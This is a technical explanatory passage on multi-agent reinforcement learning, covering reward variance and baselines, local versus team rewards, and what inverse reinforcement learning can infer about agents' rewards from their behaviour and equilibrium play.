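The difference reward is no noisier than the team reward for this learner, although it was nearly twice as noisy for a learner that estimates the gap by averaging. The last two rows do not depend on the partner's action on that trial, so an agent with exact averages learns with less noise if it ignores that action. In practice, the agent first has to learn these averages from the same noisy experience.

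Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, generalized this comparison. They consider two agents' signals: the exact Q-value of the joint action, and the exact value of the agent's own action averaged over what the others do. The first has a higher variance, and the excess is at most

(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²),

where ε is the largest advantage any agent's action can have once the others' actions are fixed, and B now stands for the largest size of the agent's log-probability gradient. The factor n − 1 is there because each additional agent adds its own random choices to the joint Q-value. With COMA's baseline, the bound falls to

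(εᵢB)² / (1 − γ²),

where εᵢ is the largest advantage of agent i's own actions. The number of agents no longer appears. These are upper limits, and they assume that the Q-values are exact.

COMA's baseline is not always the best one. It weights each Q-value by the probability of the action, but rare actions have larger log-probability gradients and so contribute more noise. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline with the least variance:

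b(s, a₋ᵢ) = E[Q(s, a) ‖∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | s)‖²] / E[‖∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | s)‖²],

where the averages are over agent i's own action. In one example, an agent has three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and Q-values 2, 1 and 100. COMA subtracts 11.7, while the best baseline is about 43.7. The variance is about 1,320 with no baseline, 1,020 with COMA's and 673 with the best one. When both actions are equally likely, as in the table above, the two baselines are the same.

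For neural networks, Kuba and colleagues use the gradient with respect to the network's final outputs, which takes much less computation. Adding their baseline to COMA and to a multi-agent version of PPO made training steadier and improved results on *StarCraft* and simulated robot tasks.

### From two agents to many

In an early test with full observation, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley trained two agents to play *Space Invaders* together, using the contents of the game's memory as the state (*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, 2021). They compared individual rewards with a team reward equal to the sum of both agents' rewards, with five training runs per setting. The choice of reward made little difference to MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO whose value estimates use all agents' information, and the team reward did not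 hurt independent learners.

Lee and colleagues suggested that independent learners did worse than MAPPO in this game because they struggled with the noisy team reward. Their own comparison counts against this explanation, since removing the noise did not help those learners. The game is also a weak test of the effect of noisy team rewards, because each agent has only one partner to add noise, the agents cannot block each other, and each can play well by pursuing its own reward.

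With more agents, the difference can be large. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, keep the local rewards separate and credit each agent only with rewards its action could have affected. Suppose agents stand in a line and each directly affects only its neighbours. Agent 1's action cannot change agent 4's state until three steps later, so agent 4's first three rewards are only noise for judging that action. Leaving them out doesn't change the average update.

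To estimate the benefit, Le and Ta give each ordered pair of agents a discount that is smaller the longer the first agent takes to affect the second, then add up the discounts. For N agents, this total Γ is about N if the agents never affect each other and about N² if they all affect each other immediately. The upper bound on the required samples is Γ/N² times the bound for the team reward, so for 100 agents that never interact, it is about 100 times smaller.

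They tested the method on a task where agents must work together to collect food, with a learned estimate of which agents affect each other:

| Learning method | Local rewards | Team reward | Only the rewards an agent could have affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

In another task, where the true connections were known, the team reward worked well for small teams but less well as the team grew. On a simplified version of *StarCraft*, the learned connections gave no improvement.

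Full observation can remove much of this advantage. Le and Ta assume that each agent chooses its action from its own local state. If all agents see the whole state and respond to it, agent 1's action can affect agent 4's choice on the next step, however far apart they are. The method can then ignore agent 4's reward only on the current step.

If a simulator can replay a step, there is no need to work out these connections. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) trained firefighting agents with MAPPO and changed only the reward. To compute the difference reward, the benchmark replayed each step without the water or other suppression that one agent had applied. The final burn score, which measures how long the cells of the map burned, was 26.6% with the team reward and 20.9% with the difference reward. The difference reward also beat a local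 reward for suppression next to the fire in all eight seed-matched pairs of runs. If those two rewards were equally good, the difference reward would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight. The replays provide measurements that the agents could not get from observation alone, so the result doesn't contradict the argument about joint-action learners.

### When faster learning leads to the wrong result

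Local rewards that agents learn quickly can still lead them away from the team's best policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) sketches a proof that when each agent sees only its own action, an equilibrium of shaped local rewards need not be the best joint policy. Seeing the other actions would not be enough to prevent this, because both agents see everything in the team game and (B, B) is still an equilibrium, even under the team reward.

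Some kinds of team reward limit the loss from using local rewards. A team reward is submodular if a contribution adds less when the other agents have already done more, as when several robots survey overlapping areas. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) gives each agent a local reward estimated from sampled runs of the agents before it in a fixed order. Its proof bounds the team's loss by the sum of the highest local returns the agents could have achieved, then relates that sum to the team's actual return plus a term for errors in the estimated rewards.

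Designers of language-model teams have to make the same choice. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), each agent's reward is a weighted team reward plus a local one. In the simplest version, the team reward is 1 for success, and the local reward is given only for output in a valid format. This local reward is easy to learn from because it depends only on the agent's own output, but it does not show whether the agent contributed to the team's success.

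*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) used only a team reward. In one of its tasks, four agents each hold a private number and can send each other messages. The team succeeds if any agent submits the complete sorted list. Eight teams attempt each problem separately, and every agent in a team receives the same signal, based on how its team's reward compares with the average of the eight.

When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent for its own success instead, the agents failed to coordinate. They describe the result as a social dilemma. Rewards in these experiments fall as the agents generate more text, so an agent that sends its number to a teammate bears part of the penalty, while the teammate gets the benefit. The team reward gives an agent a reason to help, but it makes each agent's signal noisier because the average over other teams does not remove the effect of its own teammates' choices.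 The agents cannot see one another's reasoning or actions, so these experiments don't show whether individual rewards would work better under full observation.

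## Inferring another agent's reward from its actions

In a fully observable game, an agent sees what the others do but not the rewards they receive. Trying to infer those rewards from the others' behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to 1964, when Kalman asked whether someone who observes an optimal controller can recover the cost it minimizes. They also explain that an observer might want to recover the reward rather than copy the policy, because a copied policy suits the current environment, while the reward can be used to predict what the agent will do when the environment changes.

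An observer who watches an agent for long enough can learn its policy by counting how often it takes each action in each state. If the agent sometimes tries every action in every state, the observer can also learn the transition probabilities by counting which states follow. The results below assume that the observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities exactly. Even then, many rewards fit the same behaviour, and how many depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

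### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent acts optimally and the observer knows every optimal action in every state, a change to the reward still fits the agent's actions if and only if it is optimality-preserving. To construct a reward that fits, the observer can pick any number Ψ(s) as the value of each state, give each optimal action the expected reward that the Bellman optimality equation requires, and give every other action less than would make it optimal.

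In the corridor, an observer who sees the agent always go right can therefore conclude very little about its reward. If Ψ is 0 everywhere, "right" earns nothing and "left" can have any penalty, so the agent may want to reach the goal or may only dislike moving left. A reward of zero for every move also fits, unless the observer knows the agent would sometimes take each of its optimal actions.

An observer can learn more from an agent that makes mistakes, provided that it makes worse mistakes less often. A softmax agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β Adv∗(s, a)), where β measures how consistently it picks the best one. With β = 10, this agent goes left from state 2 of the corridor 15.3% of the time. The most common action must have an advantage of 0, so the observer can calculate the advantage of "left" as ln(0.153/0.847)/10 = −0.171. The policy therefore determines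 all the optimal advantages. Shaping the reward or redistributing it over next states doesn't change these advantages, so the observer can't detect either from the policy. The observer also has to know β, because doubling the reward and halving β produces the same behaviour.

The same ambiguity remains for an entropy-regularised agent, which receives a bonus for acting randomly, with weight λ. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v there is exactly one reward of the form f(s, a) that produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

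f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) v(s').

To check this, we substitute f into the formula for the agent's optimal policy, exp([f(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) v(s') − v(s)]/λ). The terms in v cancel and leave π(a | s). These probabilities sum to 1, which is the condition for v to solve this agent's version of the Bellman equation. Replacing v with another function shapes the reward, so the observer can choose one number per state. The corridor has eight state-action rewards but only four independent action probabilities, which leaves four numbers undetermined.

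Cao and colleagues point out that a common approach, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in effect takes v to be constant. This treats the agent as if only its next reward affected its choices. In the corridor, an observer using this approach would attribute the agent's behaviour to rewards for individual moves, even if the agent were rewarded only for reaching the goal.

Sometimes the observer can ask which of two runs is better. Suppose the answers are noisy, and the same softmax formula gives the probability of preferring one run from the difference in their returns. If the observer can ask about parts of a run, it can compare a single move with doing nothing. When β = 1 and the answers favour the move 73% of the time, its reward is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Repeating this for every possible move recovers the whole reward, except for moves that never happen.

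Without noise, comparisons between action sequences give only their order. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a single state has two actions with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the better action once gives the same discounted return as taking the other twice, and this tie fixes the ratio between the rewards. In another example, only the first move earns a reward, so any positive value for that reward gives the same order.

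| Evidence from one environment | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions | Any optimality-preserving change |
| Softmax or entropy-regularised policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards for unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of runs | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Noise-free comparisons of pieces of runs | Rewards for impossible moves and the scale; in some MDPs, any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zeros at zero |

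These results assume that the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses actions. Skalse and colleagues note that people's demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or exactly softmax, so in practice the model will often be wrong.

### When the environment changes

The rewards that remain possible after observing a softmax policy all lead to that policy, so the ambiguity among them is harmless for predicting behaviour in the same environment. If the transition probabilities change, these rewards can lead to different policies.

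Suppose an agent chooses between a safe option worth 2 and a gamble that leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y otherwise. The agent receives 4 on reaching X and nothing on reaching Y. It then makes one more move, which earns nothing and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9. The table compares this reward with two others that an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour.

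| Reward | Reaching X | Reaching Y | Leaving X | Value of gamble, 75% chance of X | Value of gamble, 25% chance of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Shaped, with a potential of 10 on X | 13 | 0 | −10 | 3 | 1 |
| Redistributed | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

With a 75% chance of X, a softmax agent with β = 1 takes the gamble 73% of the time under all three rewards. If the chance falls to 25%, the agent takes the gamble 27% of the time under the true and shaped rewards, but 95% of the time under the redistributed reward. If an observer trained an agent on the redistributed reward, that agent would usually choose a gamble worth 1 over a safe option worth 2.

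Shaping still gives an equivalent reward after the change because its terms cancel on every visit to X, as long as the discount stays the same. Redistribution preserves only an average reward weighted by the old transition probabilities.

The example also shows why a redistributed reward can have any expected value after such a change. If x and y are the rewards for reaching X and Y, behaviour in the original environment requires 0.75x + 0.25y = 3. For any number L, we can also satisfy 0.25x + 0.75y = L, because two different probability distributions always give two independent equations. If L is −5, then x = 7 and y = −9. Noisy comparisons of whole runs avoid this problem because each run records which state the agent reached.

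An observer could assume that rewards depend only on the state and action, which rules out redistribution. The gamble would then have a reward of 3 whatever its outcome. But if the agent's reward actually depends on the outcome, the observer will make wrong predictions when the probabilities change.

### Watching under two discounts or two sets of dynamics

Watching an agent under different conditions can separate what it wants now from what it expects later. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward f(s, a) but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives an expression for f in terms of that agent's value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives a system of linear equations for the two unknown value functions. The reward is then determined up to adding a constant, provided that the equation

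w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s' T̃(s' | s, a) w̃(s') for all s and a

holds only when at least one of w and w̃ is constant. The tildes mark the second environment. There are as many equations as state-action pairs and two unknowns per state, so the condition usually holds when different actions have sufficiently different effects.

A change of discount separates two of the earlier corridor rewards. One gives 1 at the goal, and the other gives nothing for "right" and penalties equal to the optimal advantages for "left". With β = 10, a softmax agent in state 2 behaves as follows:

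| Reward | Goes left at γ = 0.9 | Goes left at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 15.3% | 2.3% |
| Penalties for "left" | 15.3% | 15.3% |

At γ = 0.5, delay reduces the discounted reward for reaching the goal more, so an agent with that reward turns back less often. An agent that receives only an immediate penalty of 0.171 for moving left behaves the same way under both discounts.

Changing the transition probabilities can also expose shaping, but only if the reward can't depend on the next state. If it can, shaping with the same discount works in every environment, so observing more environments won't reveal it. Suppose the gamble always gives a reward of 3. A shaped reward f(s, a) could instead give 9.75 for taking the gamble and −10 for leaving X. With a 75% chance of X, the gamble is still worth 9.75 − 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 = 3. The extra 6.75 for gambling offsets the expected later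 penalty only at that probability. With a 25% chance of X, the gamble is worth 7.5 under the shaped reward but still 3 under the original.

Even when two environments are enough in principle, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly redundant. Demonstrations also take time and money. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore studies which available environment an observer should use next, and gives algorithms for choosing it, with bounds on the number of demonstrations needed.

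Cao and colleagues show that one environment can be enough when the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state. It is not enough on a board where every move goes between a white square and a black one. At γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward on every white square and subtracting 1 on every black one leaves behaviour unchanged, because the discounted −1 on the next black square cancels each 0.9. If the agent can also stay where it is, these changes no longer cancel, and the observer can determine the reward up to a constant.

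A known deadline can help in a similar way if the reward for each move stays the same over time. As the deadline approaches, the agent has less future reward to consider, so its choices depend more on immediate rewards. These changes in its policy can reveal the reward up to a constant if the agent can reach every state and its possible routes differ enough.

### What equilibrium play reveals

In a team game or a two-agent zero-sum game, each agent can work out the other's reward from its own. In other games, an agent has to infer the other's reward from behaviour, and an outside observer has to infer both. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) points out that a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, since every set of policies is then a Nash equilibrium.

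Suppose two agents each choose between actions A and B, and they always play (A, A). If this is an equilibrium, agent 1 receives at least as much for (A, A) as for (B, A), and agent 2 receives at least as much for (A, A) as for (A, B). These are the only two constraints on eight unknown payoffs, and neither involves (B, B). Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) use the stag hunt as an example in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If both agents are seen hunting a stag, the game could be one where hunting a stag is always best, or one where it is also an equilibrium for one agent to hunt a stag and the other a hare.

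Agents that sometimes choose other actions again provide more information. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are entropy-regularised and play their actions with probabilities μ and ν. In a one-shot game, agent 1's behaviour then satisfies

Σ_b ν(b) [R₁(a, b) − R₁(a', b)] = λ₁ ln[μ(a)/μ(a')]

for any two of its own actions a and a'. The observer can therefore learn how agent 1's actions compare on average against agent 2's current policy, but not how they compare against each of agent 2's actions.

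Freihaut and Ramponi give a stag hunt where both agents receive 3 for hunting a stag together, 1 for both hunting hares and 0 for a mismatch. If λ is 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, they hunt the stag about 78.4% and 89.4% of the time. Let u be the gain from choosing the stag when the partner does, and let w be the gain from choosing the hare when the partner does. An observer who knows both values of λ and knows that the two agents have the same payoffs can write:

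0.894u − 0.106w = 2.58

0.784u − 0.216w = 2.13

The solution is about u = 3 and w = 1. Without knowing that the payoffs match, the observer would have one equation per agent, each with its own two unknowns. If λ were 2 for both agents, they would behave alike and the two equations would be the same.

Even u and w don't determine all of agent 1's payoffs, because adding a bonus that depends only on the partner's action changes neither. The observer can therefore learn how agent 1 responds to its partner without learning which action agent 1 wants its partner to take.

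Freihaut and Ramponi use entropy regularisation partly because they expect it to make the equilibrium unique, but it does not always do so. If both agents have λ = 0.1 in this stag hunt, they can settle on nearly always hunting stags or nearly always hunting hares. The equations still hold at either equilibrium, but even with the correct reward, the observer could not tell which one the agents would reach in a new environment.

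In a zero-sum game, the observer needs to recover only one payoff table instead of two. If the players have m and n actions, the table has mn entries, but entropy-regularised play gives only m + n − 2 equations. With ten actions each, that is 18 equations for 100 payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, assume that a smaller number d of known features determines the payoffs. The observed play then identifies the payoffs if and only if d of the equations for the feature weights are independent. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the observer can also recover the payoff up to a constant if it is the sum of one term for each player's action.

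When the equations have several solutions, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of possible payoffs. For one-shot games, the error in this set shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed rounds. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) also estimates the full set, whereas most earlier methods used an extra rule to select one solution. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates how randomly the players act together with their payoffs, so neither has to be known in advance. Its experiments fix the size of the payoff weights at 1. Some such convention is necessary because larger payoffs and more consistent players can produce the same behaviour.

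### Learning without the others' rewards

All these methods assume that the agents have already reached an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, ask whether agents can be guaranteed to reach one without using one another's rewards. They call a learning rule uncoupled if an agent's adjustments do not depend on the other agents' payoff functions. The rule may use the agent's own payoff function and everyone's current strategies, including the exact probabilities of their actions, which an agent does not see in an ordinary fully observable game.

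Their theorem covers rules of the form

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x contains all the agents' current strategies and uᵢ is agent i's payoff function. The rule must be deterministic and F must be continuously differentiable. Near the equilibrium, small displacements must die out exponentially, which means that every eigenvalue of the matrix of F's derivatives has a negative real part. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no such rule leads to the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The agents need not be trying to improve their payoffs, so the result does not depend on any assumption about rationality.

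One proof uses three agents with two actions each. Agent 1 earns 1 if its action differs from agent 2's, agent 2 earns 1 if its action differs from agent 3's, and agent 3 earns 1 if its action differs from agent 1's. In the only equilibrium, every agent plays each action half the time.

- We raise agent 3's payoff for one kind of mismatch from 1 to 1.1. To keep agent 3 indifferent between its actions, agent 1 must now play its first action with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. The other two agents still play theirs half the time.
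- If the rule leads to equilibrium, agent 1 must stop adjusting at 0.524 in the new game. But its own payoffs have not changed and its rule ignores agent 3's, so in the original game it would stop at the same point.
- The same is true for any small change in agent 3's payoff. In the original game, if agent 1 alone moves slightly away from one half, it therefore feels no pull back. The derivative of its adjustment with respect to its own strategy is zero.
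- By symmetry, the same holds for agents 2 and 3. All the diagonal entries of the derivative matrix are then zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

To avoid the problem, an agent could use the other agents' payoffs to calculate the equilibrium and move directly towards it. In some families of games, it doesn't need those payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can reach equilibrium in all two-player zero-sum games and in two-player potential games, which include two-agent team games. An agent's own payoffs in these games already contain information about the other's. In every game, uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, where the agents' choices may depend on one another.

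The theorem does not cover rules that use memory or random exploration, so it does not apply to independent Q-learners, which use both. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that memory and random exploration can change the result. If a game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomizes, agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach such an equilibrium with probability 1, without knowing anyone else's payoffs.
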